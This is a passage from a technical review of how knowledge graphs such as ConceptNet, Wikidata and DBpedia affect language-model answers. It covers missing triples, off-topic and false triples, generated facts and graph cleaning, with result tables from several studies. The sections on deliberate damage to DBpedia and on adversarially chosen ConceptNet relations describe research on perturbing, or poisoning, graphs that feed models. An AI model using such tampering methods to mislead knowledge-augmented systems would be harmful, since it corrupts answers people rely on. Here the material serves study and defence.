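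Two other tests also found serious visual weaknesses. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual problems, such as counting shapes and regions. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions, reports consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. Both tests deliberately chose problems of this kind, so they don't show how often models fail in normal use.

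Text questions that rely on ordinary reasoning are now much less of a problem for language models. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. The developers used to state on its website that these people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed out that claim.

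A current frontier model is therefore unlikely to need ConceptNet for commonsense facts such as what a towel is for. The graph is more useful for a small or old model, or for a system that has to show which fact supports an answer. Even with a small model, Yuan and colleagues' results suggest trying a newer model of the same size before adding the graph.

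## When the graph lacks the needed fact

A search of ConceptNet can return nothing useful for four reasons. The graph may have no node for the concept, the program may fail to find the node, the node may lack the necessary link, or the fact may be too complicated to express as a triple.

### Why a search comes back empty

ConceptNet's last release came out in 2020, so it almost certainly has no node for the AirTag, a small tracker for keys and bags that Apple began selling in 2021. A question about AirTags will match only the other words in the sentence. Specialist terms are often missing too. *WikiLink* (2022), which describes an encyclopedia-based graph for designers, compared graphs by the share of terms they contained from several categories. ConceptNet had a low share in two of the categories. *WikiLink* attributes this to ConceptNet having few terms made of two nouns, apart from the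 names of countries and regions.

Sometimes the node exists under another form of the word. ConceptNet contains (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license), but a program that looks up the exact words in "What do I need for driving?" finds "driving" and misses "drive". The British spelling "licence" wouldn't match "have license" either.

A program can also find both nodes in the graph but no link between them. *CommonsenseVIS* (2023), which describes a tool for examining how language models reason, gives an example from CommonsenseQA: "The potato might be the official vegetable of what?" The expected answer is Maryland, but the triples retrieved from ConceptNet did not connect "potato" with "Maryland" or "official vegetable".

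Other facts depend on time, degree or exceptions, which a plain triple can't express. For example, the triple (spider, CapableOf, spin webs) can't show that some species don't spin webs, and ConceptNet's format can't record that coffee is hot only for a while after someone pours it. Wikidata can attach qualifiers to a triple, such as the dates of a marriage, which helps with time but less with exceptions. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (2025) proposes fetching the original passage behind each triple to restore the lost context. This would probably help less with ConceptNet, because its volunteers mostly wrote single short sentences.

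### How much ConceptNet covers

*CommonsenseVIS* includes a rare direct measurement of coverage. An expert in language processing read 100 CommonsenseQA questions with the paths retrieved from ConceptNet, and judged that the paths covered the necessary knowledge for 91 of them. This is probably close to the best case, because the questions were built from ConceptNet.

Most concepts in ConceptNet have few assertions. *From Knowledge Augmentation to Multi-tasking* (2022) describes a chatbot that used 1.4 million ConceptNet concepts, after its developers removed entries with non-English characters or words outside the chatbot's vocabulary. Each concept had an average of 4.3 assertions, and more than half had only one. But people mostly use common words, which have far more assertions. The average Twitter message matched 2.8 concepts and brought in about 150 assertions, or more than 50 per concept.

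### The cost of a missing triple

Researchers usually study gaps in a graph by deleting facts from it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with Freebase in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*. They tested Think-on-Graph, G-Retriever and RoG, a system whose fine-tuned model plans a sequence of relations before searching. The table shows the percentage of a WebQuestionsSP question's correct answers that appeared in the response, averaged across questions.

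| Freebase triples available | RoG | Think-on-Graph | G-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.75 | 44.19 | 53.43 |
| 20% deleted at random | 72.15 | 41.61 | 50.88 |
| One triple deleted from a shortest path to the answer | 65.43 | 38.25 | 49.36 |
| No graph | 50.46 | 34.63 | 29.72 |

The methods still performed better with an incomplete graph than with none, but deleting a single triple on the path to the answer hurt performance more than deleting a fifth of the graph. Think-on-Graph, the only one of the three methods that needs no training, lost about 62% of the benefit it had gained from the graph, compared with 43% for RoG and 17% for G-Retriever.

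*MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined which triples matter most. It used 1,050 questions, each with a small set of supporting triples from Wikidata, and deleted up to 30% of each set. Deleting triples in or next to the answer lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points across 13 systems. Deleting triples that touched the entity named in the question, but not the answer, lowered F1 by at most 4.2 points, and some systems improved.

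The size of the set also mattered. For four language models that read the triples directly, losing the ones near the answer lowered scores by an average of 26.7 points when the set was small and 7.4 when it was large. The small and large sets were for different questions, so size may not be the only cause, but a small set probably leaves fewer other routes to the answer. This drawback of heavy pruning doesn't appear when the graph is complete.

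Randomly deleting facts from a graph only roughly imitates real gaps. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* that real gaps are irregular, and they built a test from real updates to knowledge instead. ConceptNet's gaps cluster around rarer words, where a model's memory is also likely to be weaker, so random deletion may understate the harm from missing facts.

### Answering from memory or from a weak link

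When the prompt lacks the needed fact, a model may still answer correctly from its training. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with complete and incomplete evidence, combining the results of four models. On one type of HotpotQA question, a system without a graph was right 97.7% of the time with complete evidence and 34.6% with incomplete evidence. Adding a graph raised accuracy with incomplete evidence only to 37.2%. On questions that combined facts from PubLayNet, a collection of document pages, accuracy with incomplete evidence was zero.

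HotpotQA is built from Wikipedia, whose facts models can usually recall, while the PubLayNet questions probably depend on details of particular documents. Everyday facts are more like those in HotpotQA, so a model can often fill a gap in ConceptNet from its training. The answer may well be true, but it is not grounded in the graph.

In a later study, *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) removed the triple that directly answered each question but kept others from which the answer followed. For example, a graph without the triple linking Justin Bieber to his brother might still list his father and his father's other son. All six systems they tested became much less likely to find that answer once its triple was removed. The systems also scored higher when the graph identified entities by name instead of by random number. The researchers take this as a sign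 that the models rely on memory, although a name also helps a model identify something as a person or a place.

A model can also base its answer on a triple that has little to do with the question. In one case, a model was asked for the source of New York City's estimated number of mortgages. The retriever missed a triple about Manhattan that implied the answer. Instead, it returned a path from the city, through an entry for a phone number, to Pace University, and the model answered "Pace University". ConceptNet's vague RelatedTo links could easily cause the same mistake.

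A model can follow a sensible path through the graph and still give the wrong kind of answer. In the earlier study, Zhou and colleagues removed Justin Bieber's nationality from the graph and asked which country he was born in. The graph still showed that he was born in London, Ontario, and that London is in Canada, but RoG answered with the city and G-Retriever with the province.

### Declining to answer

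A model could instead reply that it doesn't have enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies when models do this, using text passages rather than a graph. It defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a program can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases.

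Under this definition, the earlier prompt about the spare blanket is insufficient because it offers both a bed and a closet. A relevance score wouldn't reveal this problem, since both triples are relevant.

Joren and colleagues found that models given insufficient context answered wrongly more often than they declined. But the strongest models were still right 35% to 62% of the time, so blocking every such answer would remove many correct ones. Instead, they trained a small separate model to decide whether to let an answer through, based on the sufficiency label and the answering model's confidence. Among the answers let through, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Training a model to decline was less successful. After fine-tuning, Mistral 3 declined more often but also gave fewer correct answers.

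### Prompting with partial knowledge

If the graph lacks the needed fact, related facts might still help the model remember it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, which they call awakening, in *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions*. They chose questions that a model had failed three times, then gave it a related triple that did not contain the answer. They used only triples that the model had already judged true in three separate checks, so the triple told it nothing new.

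For example, the triple might state that Tom Gores owns the Detroit Pistons when the question is about when a team he owns won the championship. Given such triples, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.2% of the failed questions from ComplexWebQuestions, but only 3.7% of those from 2WikiMultiHopQA.

Part of this gain may come from asking the model again. Without any triples, its ten allowed answers included the right one for 30.7% of the ComplexWebQuestions questions it had failed, so it was often close already. A triple with the same relation but unrelated entities raised first-answer accuracy to 16.4%. Facts about the question's own subject helped more, but the experiment did not test an irrelevant triple, so the share of the gain due to chance is unknown.

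The researchers then removed the things named in the questions from Wikidata and Freebase, which is like asking ConceptNet about AirTags. They compared four kinds of prompt on Mintaka and the other two sets:

- no facts
- the triples most similar to the question
- triples about other things with the same relation
- the general type of the missing thing, such as "human" or "country"

The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) answered correctly with its first answer.

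| Help in the prompt | Mintaka | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 32.8 | 37.9 |
| Most similar triples | 25.9 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Same relation, other things | 42.2 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| General type | 53.9 | 42.7 | 38.6 |

On Mintaka, ordinary similarity search halved the model's accuracy. When the subject isn't in the graph, every triple the search returns is about something else. Adding the subject's general type was safest, but the model inferred that type from the question, using a list of 40 types, so the graph contributed almost nothing.

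Yan and colleagues also tried pairing the missing subject with another subject's answer. One of their examples uses the fact that Michelle Wu is the 56th mayor of Boston to help a model recall the 54th, Martin Walsh. This method would produce a false triple naming Wu as the 54th mayor. Such triples sometimes raised accuracy, but they are a poor choice for a system meant to reduce hallucination, because anyone who checked the prompt would find false evidence.

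### Linking similar nodes

When the fact is in the graph under a slightly different name, a program can connect the two nodes during the search. Gao and Metaxas (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Edges*, describe a system called INSES that does this. It starts from the nodes most similar to the things named in the question, then repeats three steps, up to six times by default:

1. A language model selects the useful triples around the current nodes and judges whether they are enough to answer the question.
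2. If they aren't, the program looks for nodes whose embeddings are close to those of the current nodes.
3. It continues from these similar nodes and from the ones in the selected triples.

For a current node *u*, the similar nodes are those among its *k* nearest that satisfy

cos(e(u), e(v)) ≥ τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. The program treats each match as a temporary link. In one graph made from an article on butterflies, "butterfly", "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies" were separate nodes. Temporary links let the search move between them. A permanent link between "butterflies" and "female butterflies" could wrongly imply that all butterflies lay eggs.

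The researchers tested INSES on graphs built from the text of three question sets. Adding the temporary links raised exact-match accuracy from 32% to 44% on MuSiQue, from 57% to 63% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 53% to 58% on HotpotQA. In another test, they built three graphs from each of 100 articles and compared INSES with each graph's usual search method. The largest gain was 27.5%, on the graphs with the most nodes and links. The gain on the sparsest graphs was 9.1%, so pruning by the language model may have mattered as much as the new links.

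This method suits ConceptNet's problem with word forms, since "driving" and "drive" should have similar embeddings. But "hot" and "cold" often have similar embeddings too, so the language model would have to reject some bad links. If no node contains the fact, a link to a similar node can supply only an analogy.

In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) try to recover the missing link. Their system uses statistics on which relations each type of thing usually has, then uses embeddings of the graph to propose what the link should lead to. The language model only chooses among these proposals, which lowers the risk that it will invent evidence. When triples were missing from the graph, the system beat comparable methods that had no training on the task. However, a link that fits the graph's patterns can still be false.

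### Generating the missing facts

COMET, the language model that BOOST uses to score sentences, can also complete triples that aren't in ConceptNet or ATOMIC. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) trained it on triples from one of these graphs to write the tail when given the head and relation. In an example from *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (2021), it gives "pouring coffee" as something that has to happen before "drinking coffee".

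People rated up to 91.7% of COMET's first proposals for ConceptNet as good, and up to 77.5% of those for ATOMIC. Even at the higher rate, about one triple in 12 would be bad. COMET also gives no warning when a subject was absent from its training data. It was trained before AirTags existed, but it would still generate a fluent tail for a triple about AirTags, presumably based on the parts of the word.

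A general language model can write whole sentences of background knowledge instead. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, showed GPT-3 five examples of a question with a helpful statement, then usually had it write 20 statements for each new question. A second model read the question with each statement separately. It chose the answer

â = argmaxₐ maxₘ P(a | kₘ, q)

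where kₘ is one of the statements, or nothing when *m* = 0. In other words, the winner is the option that receives the highest probability from any single statement.

The table compares these statements with retrieved text. In NumerSense, the model fills in missing numbers. In CommonsenseQA 2.0, it judges whether statements are true. QASC contains school science questions.

| Test and answering model | No statements, % | Generated, % | Retrieved, % |
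|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense, T5 | 64.05 | 72.47 | 65.10 |
| CommonsenseQA, T5 | 39.89 | 47.26 | – |
| CommonsenseQA, fine-tuned UnifiedQA | 85.18 | 85.34 | – |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, fine-tuned Unicorn | 70.2 | 73.03 | 73.3 |
| QASC, T5 | 48.16 | 58.32 | 76.89 |

Generated statements beat retrieved text on NumerSense, where the sources were only loosely related to the questions. On QASC, retrieval did much better because it used the same facts used to write the questions. The gain from generated statements nearly disappeared with a model already trained for CommonsenseQA, where random sentences did slightly better, at 85.42%.

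In KAPING's tests, by contrast, facts written by the model lowered average accuracy. Those tests asked about named entities and had each model write its own facts, whereas here a large model mostly wrote everyday facts for a smaller one. The size of the model that writes the facts also matters. On NumerSense, facts from versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer brought no significant improvement.

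Liu and colleagues also had two experts check statements that had changed an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, up to 50 from each of two tests. The experts judged 83% of the statements factual and 13% harmful. Of the harmful statements that had misled the model, 86% were false.

The rule for choosing an answer can make this worse, because it selects the answer that any one statement makes most probable, even if that statement is false. If a true statement gives "keys" a probability of 0.7 and a false one gives "wall" 0.9, the model would answer "wall". The statements would need to be checked against a second source, and a graph that lacks the fact can't serve as one.

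Some systems keep generated facts separate from retrieved ones. In *CogMG* (2024), the model writes the triples it needs with the unknown parts left blank, fills in the blanks from memory and logs the results for later checking. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes tests that score added triples on whether they match those deleted from the graph and whether a passage supports them. A triple written from memory can be correct and still have no source a reader could consult.

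### Falling back on text or on no facts

A system can also turn to documents when the graph doesn't help. INSES has a router that chooses between the graph and documents. A language model first judges whether a question needs three or more hops. If the question needs fewer, INSES retrieves text and searches the graph only if the resulting answer has low confidence.

The router sent 86% of HotpotQA questions to text retrieval, and exact-match accuracy rose from 58% to 68%. Text retrieval alone, with ten passages, scored 67%, so the graph added little there. The graph was more useful on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where text alone scored 41% and the combined system scored 67%.

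For ConceptNet, the program could reverse the order and try the graph first, since a lookup in a downloaded copy takes little compute. It would search documents only if the triples were insufficient. If neither source had the fact, it would give the model the question alone. Yan and colleagues' results on Mintaka favour a prompt with no triples over one filled with the nearest triples. The program should label an answer produced this way as unsupported, because the model may still be wrong.

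### Everyday reasoning about named things

Some questions need both a factual graph and everyday knowledge. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) presents 15,000 such questions, each starting with "why". One asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. Wikidata shows that An was born in 2003 and Choi became president in 1979, but the model has to supply the rule that people can't vote before they are born.

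The researchers began with general rules of this kind, many written by GPT-5.1, and kept those that two people judged valid. They then searched Wikidata for people, places and events that fit each rule. Two annotators added other possible causes, keeping only those both had found. GPT-4o judged whether a model's explanation matched any of the listed causes.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, divided by how many triples Wikidata has about the things in the question.

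| System | Less-documented things | Well-documented things |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with KGR | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.1 with KB-Binder | 18.5 | 20.5 |

KGR, which checks a draft against the graph, made almost no difference overall because it helped slightly with well-documented topics and hurt slightly with the others. KB-Binder turns each question into a database query, which doesn't work well for "why" questions because the reason isn't stored as a triple. Every system's scores may be a little low, since a valid cause that only one annotator noticed would count as wrong. Newer models would probably do better.

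Every fact about the named things was in Wikidata, so missing factual triples can't explain these results. The missing part was the general rule, which ConceptNet might not supply. One rule in the set is that someone needs no visa for an event if the host country grants short-term exemptions to citizens of that person's country. This rule connects a person, an event and two countries, while a ConceptNet triple connects only two phrases. A language model can easily generate the rule, but it would be difficult to check against ConceptNet.

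Toroghi and colleagues calculated FActScore for the explanations that GPT-4o had judged correct, checking each claim against Wikidata and then Wikipedia. Even in these explanations, all five language models tested without a graph made unsupported claims, especially about less-documented things.

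## When retrieved facts are wrong or off the topic

Retrieved triples can also make answers worse. When the triples KAPING retrieved did not contain the answer, GPT-3 did worse than with no facts. A-CAP's captions became much worse with 200 or more added concepts. KnowGPT's plain two-hop triples from ConceptNet did not improve GPT-3.5's results. Wagner and colleagues note that the nine studies in their review described few disadvantages of using a graph. Those they did describe were cost and the difficulty of finding the right path, and none involved false or misleading facts.

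### Four kinds of bad triple

Suppose someone asks, "What might I find on the bank of a river?" and a program looks up "bank" in ConceptNet. The triples below are illustrations in ConceptNet's format.

| Fault | Triple | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| False | (bank, MadeOf, water) | River banks consist of earth or rock |
| True of another sense | (bank, HasA, vault) | It concerns the kind of bank that holds money |
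| Vague | (bank, RelatedTo, slope) | It doesn't specify how the two are related |
| True but irrelevant | (bank, PartOf, river) | It doesn't help answer the question |

ConceptNet's nodes are words, so a lookup of "bank" returns facts about both money and rivers. Ranking facts by similarity to the question removes many of the wrong ones, because the word "river" in a question brings its embedding closer to facts about water. Ranking works less well when a triple about the wrong sense fits the form of the question. In the earlier example about a spare blanket, the triple (spare, AtLocation, boot of a car) would be about a spare tyre, but it could still rank highly because the question also asks where people keep a spare. A model that relied on this triple would wrongly tell the user to look in the car.

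The four faults need different remedies. A program can discard vague triples by their relation label alone, although rarer words may have few other triples. A relevance score can catch many triples that are off the topic. But a false triple may be on the topic, so a program can detect it only by checking it against another source.

### From a false triple to a false answer

Suppose a volunteer had entered (goldfish, HasA, three-second memory), a popular myth, and someone asks, "Will my goldfish remember where I feed it?" The false triple would reach the answer as follows:

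1. The program matches "goldfish" to its node and collects the triples around it.
2. The triple about memory gets the highest similarity score, because the question is about remembering.
3. A template turns it into "A goldfish has a three-second memory."
4. The model answers, "No, it will forget within seconds, so feed it wherever you like."

Goldfish can remember things for weeks or longer. A large model has probably learned this in training, so it might well have answered correctly without the triple. The error can also lead to others. After writing that the fish forgets within seconds, the model may add that the fish can't get bored in a small tank.

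A checker that compares the answer only with ConceptNet would approve the claim, as with the joke about the religious tract. ConceptNet's weights wouldn't help, because a myth many volunteers believe can have a higher weight than a true fact only one of them entered.

### Deliberate damage to DBpedia

Sui and colleagues measured the effect of wrong facts by damaging the DBpedia subgraphs in OKGQA, their test of paragraph-length answers. The damaged version, OKGQA-P, uses four kinds of change that they adapted from *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020). The examples in the last column are illustrations.

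| Change | What the program does | (Albert Einstein, birthplace, Ulm) might become |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping | Exchanges the relations of two links | (Albert Einstein, employer, Ulm) |
| Replacement | Gives a link a new relation | (Albert Einstein, record label, Ulm) |
| Rewiring | Attaches a link to a different entity | (Albert Einstein, birthplace, Lima) |
| Deletion | Removes a link | Nothing |

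The researchers increased the share of damaged links and measured the answers' FActScore. Once about half the links were damaged, answers based on separate triples or paths scored worse than step-by-step reasoning without a graph. When the damage consisted of replaced relations, this happened at about 40% of links. Connected subgraphs held up best throughout.

At least on this test, a graph can therefore contain many errors before it does more harm than good. But the baseline was slightly easier to beat because it used step-by-step reasoning, which had lowered GPT-4o's score a little. Compared with plain answers, the graph would probably stop helping at a lower error rate.

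Replacement probably did harm sooner than swapping because it corrupts the graph more. If two links have the same relation, swapping their relations changes nothing, so a graph with half its relations swapped has fewer than half its triples wrong. Replacement always changes the relation. Sui and colleagues describe the resulting triples as similar in meaning but incorrect, but their formula picks the relation that a scoring model rates least likely. In Raman and colleagues' tests on ConceptNet, the average plausibility of the triples was 0.940 on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping every relation lowered it to 0.831, and replacing every relation to 0.329.

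The study doesn't establish why subgraphs held up better. One possibility is that a connected piece of the graph contains several links around the same entity, so some correct links remain beside each damaged one.

Sui and colleagues argue that a graph like Wikidata is unlikely to have errors in half its links. That is reasonable, but deliberate tampering does more harm than random errors. Canedo cites an experiment in which deliberately misleading triples cut the F1 of the graph system RoG from 70% to 38%. A downloaded copy of ConceptNet is partly protected because nobody can add to it, but any false entries already in it will remain.

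### Trained models that kept their accuracy

Raman and colleagues had used these changes to study a different question, whether models that use ConceptNet rely on its content at all. They tested two systems that combine BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, with a network that processes paths through ConceptNet. They trained each system on the original graph, froze the system, and then altered every link in the graph.

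They also used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose new relations that would make the triples as implausible as possible while keeping the system's answers accurate. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of MHGRN, one of the two systems.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.41 | 62.00 |
| Original ConceptNet | 57.21 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 67.30 |
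| Relations replaced | 52.22 | 67.60 |
| Links rewired | 52.22 | 67.00 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.00 | 67.60 |
| Relations chosen by the trained program | 55.52 | 67.70 |
| Graph vector replaced with zeros | 53.99 | 66.40 |

On OpenBookQA, the system did almost as well with ten links as with all of ConceptNet, so facts from the graph can't explain most of its 6-point gain. When the researchers replaced the graph's vector with zeros, 4.4 points of that gain remained. Training the language model together with a graph component apparently improved it in some way that didn't depend on the graph's content.

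On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the four simple changes wiped out the 3.8-point gain from the graph, and only the trained program preserved part of it, 2.1 points. That program had searched for alterations that would do little harm to the frozen system's accuracy, whereas ordinary errors in a graph are not selected this way. The second system, RN, showed the same pattern. The paper's broad conclusion, that a graph can change drastically with little effect on accuracy, therefore fits OpenBookQA much better than CommonsenseQA.

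A wrong relation can still help a system answer a question. In one example, James decided not to print some cards because he wanted to be more personal, and the system had to choose what type of cards he used instead. ConceptNet links "print" to "handwritten" with the relation Antonym. The trained program changed the relation to NotDesires, which makes no sense, but the path still leads from "print" in the question to the right answer, "handwritten".

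Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that the system relied on most for questions it answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original ConceptNet paths for CommonsenseQA averaged 0.36 for making sense and only 0.08 for relevance. The ratings included paths to the wrong options, which may have lowered the scores, and the raters agreed only slightly. Still, the figures suggest that many retrieved paths are of little use to a person. This is compatible with the expert judgement in *CommonsenseVIS* that ConceptNet's paths covered 91 of 100 questions, because a set of paths can include the needed fact even if most are useless.

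### Random walks through ConceptNet

In *Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested a frozen model, Llama 2-Chat, on 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions. This is the CommonsenseQA study in Wagner and colleagues' review. Their program starts at the ConceptNet node closest to the question's main concept and picks the neighbouring triple most similar to the question. It then follows a random path from there, so each triple shares a node with the next. The prompt contains these triples as sentences, followed by the question.

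According to the abstract, three seemingly irrelevant sentences surprisingly improved the model's answers. The table gives the accuracy with relevant facts and with irrelevant ones.

| Facts before the question | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8 |
| The most similar triple | 58.6 |
| The three most similar triples | 57.9 |
| Two connected triples from the question's concept | 55.8 to 59.1 |
| The most similar triple and two connected ones | 59.8 |
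| Two or three connected triples from an unrelated concept | 55.6 to 57.6 |
| One to three unconnected, irrelevant triples | 53.2 to 54.0 |

The evidence that unrelated facts help is weak. Kim and colleagues tried five arrangements of two or three connected triples from an unrelated concept, and only two beat the baseline with no facts. The better of the two gained 0.7 points, or nine questions. The average of all five was 56.7%, almost the same as the baseline.

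Irrelevant triples with no connection between them did more noticeable harm, with the model answering 35 to 44 fewer questions correctly. Kim and colleagues conclude that connected facts show the model how to reason. But the model scored 56.0% with a single triple from an unrelated concept and 53.6% with a single "irrelevant" triple. One triple can't form a chain, so the two groups of triples must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the program selected them.

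Prompt layout mattered more than most of these differences. The most similar triple raised accuracy to 58.6% when it came before the question, but accuracy was only 54.6% when it came after. The researchers set no answer format, but they counted a reply as wrong if it named several options or contained irrelevant statements. Some of the gains and losses may therefore reflect the form of the model's answers.

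### Why the results differ

OKGQA-P measures claims in free text, where a false triple does harm as soon as the model repeats it. In a multiple-choice test, the same triple does harm only if it makes a wrong option look better than the right one. A model may also already know the everyday facts that CommonsenseQA tests, whereas OKGQA's questions about people and events require many specific details.

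The systems in Raman and colleagues' study were also trained to combine a question with a vector from the graph, and that training accounted for much of their gain on OpenBookQA. A frozen model that reads triples in its prompt has had no such training, so any benefit has to come from the prompt. The study is therefore a poor guide to how well a frozen model would tolerate errors.

Irrelevant facts also seem to affect models differently from false ones. In one of Canedo's experiments on four newer models, each prompt contained 50 Wikidata triples, always including the path to the answer. Canedo gradually replaced the other triples with ones retrieved for a different question. Replacing them all left about half the prompt off the topic, but F1 rose by only 0.003, effectively no change. The result was similar for 48 questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, so the models weren't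 simply ignoring the prompt.

The irrelevant triples in each prompt all came from one other question, which may have made them easier to recognise as a separate subject. Canedo notes that scattered errors could have a different effect. Kim and colleagues' unconnected triples were scattered and hurt performance, although their model was also much older.

Together, the studies suggest that a current model can ignore much irrelevant material if the answer is also in the prompt. False statements about the subject of the question are more dangerous, especially in free text. No study has tested this directly by giving one frozen model both irrelevant and false triples from ConceptNet and counting the false claims it makes.

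### When models follow the prompt and when they resist

When a retrieved triple contradicts something a model learned in training, such as that goldfish remember for weeks, the model has to follow one or the other. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment with false statements about Wikidata facts, most of the models nearly always followed the prompt unless the instructions included a warning that it might contain errors.

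In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that instructions don't give full control in either direction. They first identified factual questions that a model answered the same way even when they reworded them. They then wrote passages that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. If a model answered that a boulder had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the planet's gravity, and an absurd one would attribute them to a dance party.

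When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate with agreeing passages, 71.8% with absurd contradictions, and 33.7% with plausible ones. When told to answer only from the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with absurd contradictions than with agreeing passages. The model therefore did not reliably follow either instruction.

These were passages of text, and a bare triple may be less persuasive. But the effect of plausibility is still a concern for ConceptNet, because its errors probably include many popular myths. A model could easily reject the claim that a river bank consists of water but accept the goldfish myth.

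Models also relied more on a passage when Sun, Bai and Dredze repeated it, and when they still answered wrongly, they tended to give the answer that appeared most often. Several triples that express the same false claim might therefore do more harm than one.

It is harder to predict when a model will keep its own answer despite a contradicting prompt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models rely on memory for well-known facts and defer to the prompt when they are less confident. But according to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the best predictor, ahead of how well known a fact is, is whether it is changeable or disputed. Models were harder to persuade about such facts. Most of ConceptNet's facts are both well known and stable, so the first finding suggests that models would reject false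 versions of them, and the second suggests the opposite.

Simple arithmetic shows when following the prompt pays off. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly from memory, *p* the share of retrieved facts that are correct, and *c* the share of questions on which the model follows the retrieved fact. If *c* is the same for true and false facts, and the model's memory is equally good in both cases, then

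accuracy = c × p + (1 − c) × a

change from adding facts = c × (p − a)

Suppose 95% of the retrieved facts are correct and the model follows them 99% of the time. On obscure questions that it could answer only 30% of the time without retrieval, accuracy would rise by about 64 points. On everyday questions that it could already answer 98% of the time, accuracy would fall by about 3 points because retrieval would cause more hallucinations than it prevented. A current model can probably already produce most of the facts in ConceptNet, so even a low error rate in the retrieved facts could outweigh the benefit.

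A model that followed true facts more often than false ones would do better than this formula predicts. All the statements in Jeripity Venkata's experiment were false, so it can't show whether warning a model about errors helps it favor true facts over false ones. A warned model might also reject true facts.

### Errors in automatically extracted graphs

Many newer systems use a language model to extract triples from documents, which adds another source of error. ConceptNet has a similar problem because software parsed its triples from volunteers' sentences.

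Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026), in *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, studied such errors with stories about families. Three small language models had to work out how two characters are related, which can require combining up to ten facts. The models extracted the family relationships themselves and found about 71% of the true ones on average. The researchers also trained a graph neural network to infer the missing relationship from the triples and give the language model its conclusion as a hint. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent.

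| What the model receives | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 7.54 | 16.13 | 13.45 |
| Story and true facts | 8.21 | 20.80 | 15.55 |
| Story and extracted facts | 6.01 | 16.61 | 1.64 |
| Story and hint | 12.60 | 20.32 | 19.75 |
| Story, extracted facts and hint | 12.40 | 20.52 | 14.98 |

The larger Gemma model almost stopped giving correct answers when the extracted facts were added to its prompt, even though the prompt still contained the whole story. Its score is so low that problems with its answer format may have contributed. Llama was hardly affected, so a model's size doesn't predict how much bad triples will hurt its accuracy. True facts also helped less than one might expect, which suggests that these models have trouble using even correct triples.

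The graph network's accuracy also fell, from 60.69% with true facts to 24.88% with extracted ones. Kelesis and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up along a chain of facts. If a program has a 71% chance of finding each fact, independently of the others, it has about a 50% chance of finding both facts in a two-step chain and a 25% chance of finding all four in a four-step chain. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most of the models did worse on two-step questions than on those with three or four steps.

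### Merging duplicates and filtering triples

One remedy is to clean the graph before anyone searches it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, did this with graphs that a language model had extracted from documents. Such graphs often contain several nodes for one thing, such as "LLM", "LLMs" and "Large Language Models". Their method has two parts:

- **Merging.** A program groups nodes that are likely to match, compares their embeddings and combines the most similar ones. By default, this removes 40% of the nodes.
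- **Filtering.** A language model gives each triple a reliability score, and the program deletes those that score below 0.2.

The researchers tested four retrieval systems on questions about agriculture, computer science, law and a mixture of subjects. A language model compared the answers based on the original and cleaned graphs and preferred those from the cleaned graph 50.0% to 58.4% of the time, or about 53% on average. Merging helped more than filtering, and merging nodes at random was worse than using either part of the method alone.

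These gains are modest, and they don't show that hallucination fell. The language model rated how comprehensive, diverse and helpful the answers were, not whether their claims were true. The clearest benefit is that, on two of the four sets of questions, the researchers could remove 70% of the graph's nodes without making the answers worse.

Merging nodes would help ConceptNet less. It could combine "drive" with "driving", but the larger problem is that one node often covers several meanings, as with "bank". Fixing that would require splitting nodes, and careless merging would make it worse.

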